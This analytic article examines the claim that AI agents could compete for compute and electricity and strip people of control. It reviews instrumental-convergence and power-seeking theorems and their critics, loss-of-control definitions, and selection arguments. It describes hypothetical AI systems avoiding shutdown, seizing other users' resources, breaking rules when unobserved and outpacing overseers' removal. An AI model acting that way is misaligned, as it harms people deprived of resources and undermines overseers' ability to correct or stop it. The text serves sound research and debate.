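# Competition among AI systems for electricity and computing power, and the risk of losing control

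## The claim and the terms it uses

People, and the companies and governments they run, currently decide who gets the electricity, computer chips and other inputs that artificial intelligence needs. Some researchers and commentators warn that as companies deploy more AI systems with less supervision, the systems might compete for these inputs, start deciding among themselves who gets them, and leave people with too little and no way to undo it. Nobody has observed this whole sequence. The warning draws on older arguments about machines that gather resources whatever their purpose, on evolutionary reasoning like that of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and on ordinary economics.

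An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, with little human direction. An agent assigned to repair a program, for example, can write code, run it, read the error messages and try again for hours, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. *Compute* is the processing capacity these systems run on, meaning chips, memory and machine time. An agent with more compute can work faster and try more approaches, so the warning usually starts with compute and turns to electricity later.

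### Coxon's warning and the column that extended it

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post on the social network X. Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In the post, Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than the best human minds, and claimed that the people building it privately believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Coxon mentioned resources in one line, quoted by NPR (2026), predicting that future systems will "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight and acquire real power and resources". eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported, however, that Coxon does not think today's AI is an immediate threat to civilisation.

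Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path to How Artificial Intelligence Could Wipe...* (2026), an article on the broadcaster Megyn Kelly's site, reports that he also rated the danger from publicly available models as low. His main fear was that an AI might improve itself faster than its developers could follow.

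Within two days the post had more than 150 million views and had drawn complaints. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called it vague because it offered no proof, no examples that regulators could act on, and no remedy. She quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who pointed out that Coxon had disclosed nothing non-public about either company. These complaints concern missing evidence of wrongdoing, which is slightly different from a missing mechanism. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, came closer to objecting to the missing mechanism in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* He asked how exactly it would happen, and he ranked the stock answer, that no human could foresee what a superintelligence would do, last for both precision and probability. The objection has some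 force, because the widely quoted lines of Coxon's post name abilities and an outcome but don't explain how one would lead to the other.

Other critics questioned the motive for the warnings or their focus on extinction. AI companies have long been accused of exaggerating the dangers of their products to raise their own value, and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry itself has imposed. Coxon answered in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill others. The security experts consulted for Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* want tighter oversight, without panic, in response to the incidents already on record. None of these objections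 bears on whether AI agents would compete for electricity.

A week after the resignation, O'Sullivan (2026) sketched a mechanism in *What really happens when AI models start competing with each other*, a column on the news site IrishDentist.ie. O'Sullivan argues that a system does not have to want to survive to act as if survival matters, because shutdown makes its task harder to finish, while tools and compute make it easier. The column compares many agents in one data centre to a hundred drivers looking for ten parking spaces, who all have a reason to get there first even though none of them hates the others. An agent that wins more compute can plan better and may find ways to win still more, while agents that always give way lose out to agents that defend what they have. Because compute depends on data centres, electricity, cooling, chips and capital, the competition could spread to energy,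 then to infrastructure, and finally to who decides how resources are distributed. In O'Sullivan's account, a system built only to increase its compute would treat a hospital or a city as "energy present, but not available".

O'Sullivan presents this as a concrete version of Coxon's concern, but doesn't quote Coxon to support it. The text also appears to be a translation from Italian, since at one point it says "many cars" act together where it should say "machines", and *macchine* can mean either. Coxon's own interviews had a different emphasis. O'Sullivan offers a story without the Terminator, whereas Coxon said in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from that film. The NPR interview by Pierre, Detrow and Jarenwattananon (2026), *Former Anthropic researcher outlines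 threat of AI going rogue*, was about rogue AI. It is safest to credit O'Sullivan with the chain from compute to electricity to allocation (the decision about who gets how much), and Coxon with the line about power and resources.

### Five steps

Taken apart, the warning consists of five claims:

1. AI systems seek scarce inputs such as compute and electricity.
2. Many of them compete for these inputs, or divide them among themselves.
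3. People lose their say over the division.
4. Human needs go unmet.
5. People cannot reverse it.

The car park illustrates step 2 well and step 3 hardly at all. Drivers can compete for spaces without gaining any say in how many there are or who may enter, because the owner decides that. O'Sullivan connects the two steps by supposing that a capable agent could work out what its chips depend on, much as people know that making bread takes more than an oven. But that knowledge alone would not give the agent control over those things. To gain a say over the electricity supply, agents competing inside a data centre would also need money, access to control systems, or people willing to act for them.

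Step 4 concerns how much of a resource people receive. They could lose their say over it and still receive enough, if supply grew quickly or if whatever divided it happened to leave them a sufficient share. Step 5 distinguishes a permanent shortage from a temporary one, since a shortage that an engineer can end by disconnecting a building is a familiar problem.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. For illustration, if each of the five steps had a 70 per cent chance, the whole chain would have a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7⁵). The steps are not independent. An AI system able to take the allocation of electricity away from people would probably also be good at keeping it, so step 5 becomes much more likely once step 3 has happened.

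### Three versions of the warning

People who talk about AI and resources often have different events in mind. In the oldest version, a single AI takes the resources. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that resources and energy help with any goal, so a very intelligent system will by default disempower anyone in its way. In another episode, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described AIs that use the world for "their own weird purposes, and we die as a side effect". The standard illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. This version doesn't require step 2, because the AI has no rivals, and it depends entirely on one system being able to overpower everyone else.

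Walsh, in the Australian Human Rights Institute commentary, objects that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with power. Factories need planning permission, opponents go to court, and activists stand in front of bulldozers. In terms of the five steps, Walsh is saying that step 3 does not follow from step 1. This is a good objection if the AI has to work through human institutions, but a weaker one if it is the kind of system Coxon described, which can hack anything and would not apply for permits. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the physical world a very capable program could control without anyone's consent.

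In O'Sullivan's version, many AIs compete and no single one takes over. Each agent pursues its own assignment and none aims to harm people, but the rivalry itself crowds people out, just as traffic jams form although no driver set out to block the road. This scenario requires less of any individual system than the paperclip story does, and there is no single machine to switch off. However, rivals get in each other's way, and many agents fighting over a data centre might be easier for people to manage than one agent that holds all of it. The many-AI version therefore depends heavily on how agents behave when they share something scarce, which researchers can test.

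In the remaining version, AI gets the resources by paying for them in a market and breaks no rule. This is already beginning, with companies as the bidders. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *Dylan Patel*, the notes to his conversation with the semiconductor analyst of that name, that Anthropic and OpenAI are on course to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years because they make more money from it than other buyers and can "outbid everyone". Ordinary customers have noticed the competition for electricity, and 77 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Fortune (2026) were worried about increases in electricity rates. So far, human executives do the bidding and human regulators can intervene. The market version would involve a loss of control only if AI agents held the budgets or made the decisions, and the people priced out had no political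 means of changing the rules.

### Compute, power and energy

All three versions eventually involve electricity because computing depends on it. A chip calculates by switching billions of transistors on and off. Each switch uses a little energy, and nearly all of that energy becomes heat, which cooling equipment must use more electricity to remove. A data centre also cannot store unused computing time, so any hour when the chips are off is lost.

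Engineers distinguish *power*, the rate at which something uses energy, from *energy*, the total amount it uses over time. They measure power in watts and energy in watt-hours. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, as Leahy mentioned on Clearer Thinking. Over a day that comes to 480 watt-hours, or about half a kilowatt-hour. A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts, which is 100 million watts, uses 2,400 megawatt-hours in the same day. (The "real power" in Coxon's post presumably meant influence.)

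The distinction matters for step 4 because an electricity grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment. Its *capacity*, the most it can supply at one time, is a limit on power. A region can generate plenty of energy over a year and still face an *overload*, when demand exceeds capacity, on one hot evening. Whether AI would leave people without enough electricity therefore depends on the time and place.

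### Misalignment and loss of control

An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intended. Suppose a company tells an agent to finish its calculations quickly, and the agent does so by blocking everyone else's calculations. The agent is misaligned because the company wanted speed only within the usual limits. O'Sullivan's system that only ever increases its own compute is a more extreme case. The market version of the claim doesn't require misalignment, since an agent that outbids a hospital for electricity may be doing what its owner intended.

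*Loss of control* is harder to define. Here it means a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system or a group of them. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and found that others use the phrase differently. Even the two definitions with the broadest expert input differ on whether to include step 5 above. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, reserves the term for cases with no clear path back to control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible.

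Stix and colleagues propose degrees of loss of control instead. They took twelve concrete scenarios from the literature and placed each on scales of severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). This produced three categories with deliberately inexact boundaries. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but stay below the economic damage threshold the US government uses to mark a national-level event. *Bounded loss of control* means great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* means harm that is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

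In the case of electricity, an agent that takes other users' machine time until an administrator stops it would be a deviation. Agents that tied up a region's power supply for a week might reach the bounded degree. The outcome that the warning describes is harder to classify, because people would be permanently short of electricity and unable to change that, but not extinct. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their scheme because they consider it too uncertain to place.

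In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that the concept rests on "surprisingly weak foundations" because even authors who discuss it at length, including Stix and colleagues, never establish what control is. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things: the ability to set and revise goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and subsystems whose goals fit those of the larger system. A city trying to keep its hospitals powered, for example, could fail if it didn't know how much electricity they need, couldn't decide who gets priority, lacked the switches and reserves to enforce that decision, or used grid software that served a different goal.

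On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption is enough, and systems far below superintelligence can cause it. Chin and colleagues say that the potential for such losses has long existed. A household that can no longer afford its electricity bill has lost some control in their sense, even if AI had nothing to do with it. Because the term covers both that household and the end of human self-government, it needs a good deal of qualification each time someone uses it. But their definition also includes a case that the narrower one misses. In the market version, every AI system might remain obedient and every off switch might work, yet people could still end up "unable to meaningfully command resources", a phrase that Chin and colleagues take from earlier work by Kulveit and others.

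## Why an AI with almost any goal might seek more resources

Researchers have debated the first of the five steps, that AI systems seek scarce inputs, for almost twenty years. The usual argument for it, which O'Sullivan's column summarizes, relies on *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues because they help it reach another goal. Aspiring doctors and aspiring violinists both need money for tuition. Similarly, an AI that designs bridges and an AI that searches for new medicines could both do more with extra compute and electricity.

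In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He expected these drives to appear "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers may be able to remove them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, adds that AI systems will have reason to take resources others already hold "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". The same passage mentions a harmless alternative, developing better ways to use existing resources, such as solar and fusion energy.

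Bostrom (2012) gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning one the agent pursues for its own sake. A very intelligent machine could have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* adds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, acquiring resources is one such goal because an AI could turn time, space, matter and usable energy into extra hardware, backups and protection. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns without any urge to do so, because not filing would cause trouble for their other plans.

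### When taking resources pays

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into a finite number of regions, each of which is always in one of a finite number of states. At every time step, the agent distributes its resources, which can be energy, matter or technology, among the regions and takes an action in each. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it has put there, and an action may use up resources, preserve them or produce new ones. The agent scores the final state of each region and chooses the plan that leads to the highest total score.

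Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an agent *indifferent* to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. They prove that every optimal plan still takes resources from such a region if two conditions hold. First, the agent can take the resources in a way that needs only what it can spare and returns more than it uses, as solar panels eventually return more energy than it took to make them. Second, the resources let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them.

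Suppose that people hold 10 units of energy in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and that taking them costs the agent 3 units. Taking nets 7 units and leaving people alone nets nothing, so the agent takes the energy if it has any use for 7 more units. The choice changes with the numbers:

| Cost of taking the 10 units | Net gain from taking | Net gain from trading | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
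| 3 | 7 | no trade on offer | take |
| 12 | −2 | no trade on offer | leave alone |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | take |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | trade |

If an agent uses up 3 units of resources to take 10, it gains 7, so any trade that yields more than 7 is better. If taking the 10 units would use up more than 10, the agent is better off not taking them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent will trade as long as trading gains it more than taking. They expect this to last only while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, because a stronger agent can take things using fewer resources.

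Some concern for people does not automatically protect them either. If the 7 units of energy would add 7 points elsewhere, and the worst state of the human region scores only 5 points below the best, the agent still scores higher by taking the energy. If the difference is 50 points, the theorem no longer guarantees this. Having plenty of resources elsewhere does not remove the incentive either, although the physicist Frank Tipler has suggested it would. An agent that can collect 1,000 units from the asteroid belt ends up with 1,007 if it also takes the 7 from the human region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, or about 3 kilowatt-hours, so the Earth would be worth harvesting unless doing so took a lot of resources.

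But the model makes taking resources look easier than it is. The agent acts in every region at every step, so taking energy from people never distracts it from other work. Only the final state counts, so delay is not in itself a disadvantage. The agent can also predict what will happen in each region, including how any people there would respond. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their result "may have little bearing" on the plans that a system with limited abilities would find.

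A toy world made of bits (zeros and ones) illustrates the theorems. The agent gains a unit of energy by burning a bit, which ruins it permanently, and spends a unit to flip a bit. It tries to get as many ones as possible, and it gives each region a weight. If the human region has a weight of zero and there are enough zeros to flip elsewhere, the agent burns all the bits in the human region, or all but one. If the weight is above zero, the agent turns some of the region's bits into ones and burns nearly all the rest. The agent does not leave the region as people arranged it in either case.

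The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the zero-weight case adds little, since everyone already knew that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat it badly. In the other case, he says, human designers would presumably set the weights, and if they gave the human region a large one, resources would flow into it. This is a fair criticism of the example, but a large weight does not make the agent value the right things. An agent that fills the human region with ones has improved it by its own measure, but people may have wanted something else. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that human preferences are too complicated for this to work out well by default. Thorstad replies that they assert this without arguing for it, and the model alone is not enough to settle the question.

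### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares start from an agent with a given set of scores, while *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) considers all the goals an agent might have. It uses the *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward. The model consists of a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A *policy* is a rule for picking an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time.

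Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect future reward from it, taken over many possible reward functions. The power of a state *s* is (1 − γ)/γ times the average of *V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*), where *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward obtainable from *s* onwards and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. They subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and cannot change that reward. γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more later rewards count. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state in which the agent can stay, or leave for one other state and remain there, has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the higher of two rewards.

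The main proofs work by counting the ways rewards can be assigned to outcomes. For example, suppose a robot can end up in room A, in room B or switched off. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these endings in six orders, and being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them. In the other four, a robot that maximises its long-run average reward stays on. With a thousand possible endings, being switched off would get the highest reward in only one order in a thousand. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this and apply it to the video game Pac-Man. If the rules of movement stay the same but the rewards are rearranged, avoiding the ghosts is optimal under most arrangements, because death leads to a single "game over" state and survival leads to thousands of others.

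The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An agent that must stay on has a reason to protect its electricity supply, but not necessarily to enlarge it. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet understand when seeking power disempowers others. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is not optimal for most reward functions. Their proofs assume a finite world that the agent can observe completely, and an agent that has found an optimal policy, conditions that few real tasks meet.

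A later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption of optimality. It assumes only that the decision procedure is *retargetable*, meaning that changing a setting can redirect it towards other outcomes. Any procedure that depends on the expected value of outcomes is retargetable. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes from this that, to the extent that trained systems optimise the reward they were trained on, most settings of that reward would lead them to seek power.

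Thorstad mainly objects to this approach because nobody picks rewards by shuffling them. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the moral value of these acts would favour something other than helping, but that tells us very little about what a decent person will do. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to specify good rewards, but suspect that rewards free of harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

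Thorstad also shows that the theorems' implications depend heavily on how the modeller describes shutdown. Suppose we replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most rewards favour going there. A defender of the theorems could accept this, but then a simple design change would solve the problem. The defender could instead say that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. That seems right to me, but it means no longer counting states without considering what they contain.

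### Useful to have and worth getting

An agent won't necessarily pursue extra resources, even if they would help with almost any goal. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates these two claims in *Instrumental Divergence*. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. In the worked example, if the agent spends 3 units trying to gain 10 and loses the 3 whether or not it succeeds, it needs a better than 30 per cent chance of success to come out ahead on average. If it could make a trade worth 4 units instead, it needs a better than 70 per cent chance for the attempt to be the better choice.

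One might answer that everything would have a low cost for a superintelligent system. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent prefers to avoid, so this answer makes a claim about the system's desires, which the orthogonality thesis leaves open.

Gallow then assumes, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what a rational agent would do. In any single choice between two options, such as taking the electricity or leaving it, the agent is equally likely to choose either. Gallow does find that the agent leans towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that make further choices possible. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.) None of these leanings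 amounts to a tendency to gather resources. For example, a game of Russian roulette that offers every survivor another round involves more possible choices than walking away, so an agent that leans towards further choices may well play.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney defends part of the original claim. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. Suppose that more money, energy or compute widens this range in every direction, so that the agent can do better at any goal. Then any agent that maximises its expected score, and isn't indifferent between all outcomes, will choose the larger amount and accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney admits that real options can rarely be ranked this way, because most choices open some possibilities and close others.

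Tarsney and Gallow reach different results mainly because they allow the agent to care about different things. In Tarsney's model, the agent ranks only final outcomes, and having more energy never rules out an outcome it could have reached with less. Gallow's agent may also care about how it reaches them. For example, an AI that calculates digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize a power station. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. The possibility of a dislike would then mean we couldn't be certain what the agent will do, but might not remove the overall tendency to seek power.

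### How much an agent would seek

Thorstad thinks that defenders of the argument still have to show that many kinds of agent would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, which is a much stronger claim than they have proved. Thorstad values money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of arrest, because other people's welfare matters too. The models of power-seeking leave out such considerations. They describe machines that could defeat humanity but cannot weigh the reasons against doing so, although existing AI systems already reproduce many human moral judgements. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis partly answers this objection, since a system can understand a moral rule without having any motive to follow it, and whether it has that motive depends on its training.

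This objection weakens the later steps of the warning more than it weakens step 1, which requires AI systems to seek scarce inputs but not to seek all of them. Tarsney's results indicate that agents with unknown goals may want quite different kinds of power. An agent that finds nearly every outcome acceptable mainly needs protection against a few disasters, while one that is hard to please needs a way to reach a few excellent outcomes. An observer often can't predict an agent's choice without knowing which kind it is.

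Near-absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome has little need to choose between kinds of power. Tarsney concludes that it would tempt most agents of this type, unless they could already expect very good results or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. The argument has much less predictive value in a world of many strong parties, where none can hope for such control. It therefore supports the older scenario of a single AI that takes everything more than O'Sullivan's scenario of many agents competing for compute, which needs separate arguments about rivalry and selection.

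An AI can also seek power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. People or AIs compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Competition for electricity when the grid is overloaded is closer to this second case.

### Tasks that end

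Many goals give an AI little reason to keep acquiring resources. Gallow's example is an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Building a larger computer first would be irrational because it would delay the delivery. Such a goal is *bounded*, meaning that beyond some point, more resources add nothing. The goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible is unbounded, and Bostrom argues in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Gallow quotes, that an AI with that goal would often have reason to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources".

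The formal models support this distinction. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model, an agent that can already reach its highest possible score gains nothing from the extra 7 units. It can act optimally with or without taking them, so even a small downside that it cares about is enough to make it leave them. Turner and colleagues' broadest theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over an endless future. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no general preference for keeping options open.

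An agent with a small task can still have a slight incentive to acquire resources, because success is rarely certain. If an agent has a 99 per cent chance of delivering the milk, all the electricity in the world could improve its chances by at most one percentage point. It would try to gain that point only if doing so had almost no downside. Developers would therefore want acquiring resources to have a downside that the agent takes into account, rather than rely on the task being small.

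Designers could also build agents that accept any plan above a certain standard instead of searching for the best one, an idea that Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace to the economist Herbert Simon. They warn that this may not be safe, because an agent could meet the standard by building a second, more powerful system that does maximise. Some modest tasks also have no natural end. An AI that keeps a hospital's lights on needs a limited amount of power indefinitely, so it always has a reason to hold reserves.

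### Systems trained to finish long tasks

Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, which limits what we can learn about real systems from several of these arguments. Gallow's even odds and Tarsney's unranked options both assume an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals. They are good objections to predicting disaster from pure theory, but they provide no reassurance about a particular product. The objection that Turner and colleagues assume optimal behaviour weakens their proof, but it isn't reassuring either, because an agent that is far from optimal can still learn in training that more machine time gets more jobs done. It is uncertain whether training produces a system that pursues reward at all. Turner and Tadepalli call their own extension to advanced trained agents speculative, and Thorstad notes that what a system learns internally may differ from what its training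 rewards.

The objections about cost, design and bounded tasks do apply to trained systems. Developers might train an agent to complete week-long programming jobs on shared chips, with a reward that depends only on whether the finished program works. Other users' jobs don't affect the reward, which is close to the indifference in Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model, so the agent has a reason to take those users' machine time if that helps it finish. As Thorstad's point about designers suggests, developers can change this incentive by lowering the agent's reward for using compute and for taking what belongs to others. However, training can only penalise behaviour that the developers detect.

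An agent also has more reason to acquire resources when its task is long, because spending 3 units now to gain 10 later makes sense only if enough time remains to use them. An agent with ten minutes to fix a bug would waste most of that time looking for extra chips, while one with a month could gain back many times the effort. Even in a month-long job, the reason to acquire more fades as the job nears completion. But as developers train agents for longer assignments, the milk-delivery objection applies to fewer agents.

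## Whether competition would favour the AI systems that take the most

Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without planning to, because the resistant ones survive and multiply. *Selection* is the spread of traits that help their carriers persist or multiply. It might produce acquisitive AI systems in the same way, even if none of them reasoned about instrumental goals. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, writing in Quillette (2026), finds it strange that people who worry about AI neglect this possibility, because selection is known to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. Boudry nevertheless doubts that selection is making AI systems selfish.

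### Hinton's two chatbots

Geoffrey Hinton gave the best-known version of the argument in a television interview, BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). Companies already build a kind of self-preservation into chatbots, so that they keep working when a data centre has problems. Hinton asks us to imagine two chatbots, one slightly more self-interested than the other. The more self-interested one will take more data centres, because they would make it smarter. The chatbots then compete, and "the most competitive one wins, and we will be left in the dust". Noema paraphrases Hinton as expecting the most intelligent systems to become the most aggressive, which is a stronger claim than he made in the interview.

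As in O'Sullivan's column, each gain in compute makes the next one easier. A chatbot can grow this way without reproducing, as an empire does. But companies currently decide how many chips each model runs on, so a self-interested chatbot would gain nothing unless it persuaded the company to provide more or found a way around it. The self-preservation that Hinton mentions is also quite limited, since a program that switches to a backup server after a fault won't necessarily try to get a second data centre.

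### Three conditions for selection

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, makes the case in more detail. It uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ (*variation*), later ones must resemble earlier ones (*inheritance*, which Hendrycks calls retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (*differential fitness*). The Price equation expresses this mathematically. If copies keep a trait unchanged, its average changes in each round by Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*, where *z* is how much of the trait a system has, *w* is how many copies it leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. If systems with more of the trait leave more copies, the covariance is positive and the average rises. Genes do not appear in the equation, so it can apply to software.

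AI models meet all three conditions to some extent. Developers train them differently, and customers adapt them to their own work. A new version usually reuses much of the data and design of the previous one, and companies imitate their rivals' successes. Some models gain far more users than others.

It is harder to argue that selection would act on copies of one model, because selection needs differences and digital copying is almost perfect. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution for this reason in *The Selfish Machine?*. Copies of a model can still differ in their instructions, memory or further training. In Hendrycks's example, most companies tell their agents not to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. If agents given the second instruction earn more money, other companies may adopt it, and the trait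 would then spread without any change to the underlying model.

Selection can also act on companies, because they have different policies, tend to keep them, and grow at different rates. Hendrycks expects companies that delegate more to AI to outcompete those that hold back, and delegation to increase until AI agents have access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. This could give AI systems more control over resources even if the systems became no more inclined to acquire them.

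The three conditions imply that some traits will spread, but not which ones. Hendrycks expects selfish traits to spread because an agent that can break a rule when nobody is watching has more options than an agent that never breaks it. This is an advantage only if the agent can tell when nobody is watching. Hendrycks defines selfishness broadly, as behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. By this definition, an AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, includes as another example AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. Selfishness in this sense could therefore spread without any agent taking someone else's chips.

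### How a small advantage spreads

Suppose 1 per cent of the agents in a population grab extra resources, and the grabbers' numbers grow 10 per cent faster than the others' in each round. The ratio of grabbers to others starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.1 each round. Grabbers make up half the population after n rounds, where 1.1ⁿ = 99, which gives about 48 rounds. Their share rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point in the first round, but by more than two points per round near the halfway mark.

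If overseers also remove 15 per cent of the grabbers each round, the odds change by a factor of 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935, and the grabbers decline. Removing just over 9 per cent would be enough to stop them from spreading. The result depends on how well the overseers can tell the two kinds of agent apart:

| Grabbers removed each round | Others removed by mistake | Factor by which the odds change | Result |
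|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.1 | half the population after about 48 rounds |
| 15% | 0% | 0.935 | odds halve about every 10 rounds |
| 5% | 0% | 1.045 | half the population after about 104 rounds |
| 15% | 10% | 1.039 | half the population after about 120 rounds |

The third row shows what might happen if grabbers became better at hiding. In the last row, the overseers still catch 15 per cent of grabbers, but they also remove so many harmless agents that the grabbers spread anyway.

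A round could take months or less than a second. If each round is a new model release and these come every three months, 48 rounds take twelve years, which leaves plenty of time to respond. Hendrycks imagines AIs that modify their own copies up to thousands of times an hour. At that rate, 48 rounds would take minutes. The example also assumes that the 10 per cent advantage never changes, although grabbers might lose it once they were mostly competing with each other.

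### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. People have often killed dogs that attacked humans, or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds are now gentle and obedient. Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is *blind*, meaning that no intelligent agent chooses which individuals reproduce. GPT-5, for example, exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild and reproduced.

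One of Hendrycks's own examples fits the breeding comparison well, because competition favoured the product that served its users better. Google's Chrome browser displaced Internet Explorer, even though Microsoft had prevented users from removing Internet Explorer and some websites required it. People stopped using Internet Explorer because it had a reputation for being slow and insecure.

Competition can also make a dangerous technology safer. Boudry and Friederich give the example of airlines, which compete partly on their safety records. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But airline passengers have a strong reason to choose a safe airline because their own lives are at risk. When a customer's agent takes other people's machine time, the customer benefits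 and the other people lose that time. Resource-grabbing is therefore more like pollution, which customers rarely stop by choosing a different company.

Breeders can also select for dangerous traits. Boudry and Friederich note that some dog breeds are dangerous because people wanted aggressive dogs, and that an army could likewise select the most lethal AI. They call any system whose reproduction people control "domesticated", however dangerous it is.

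### Selection that nobody intends

Darwin described an intermediate case, "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without meaning to change it. Companies could do the same with AI agents. Suppose agents that take other users' machine time finish 90 of 100 jobs, while more restrained agents finish 80. A company that looks only at finished jobs will choose the first kind, even if nobody there wants an acquisitive agent. It would probably notice the extra machine time if it had to pay for it, but perhaps not if the only effect was to slow other users' jobs.

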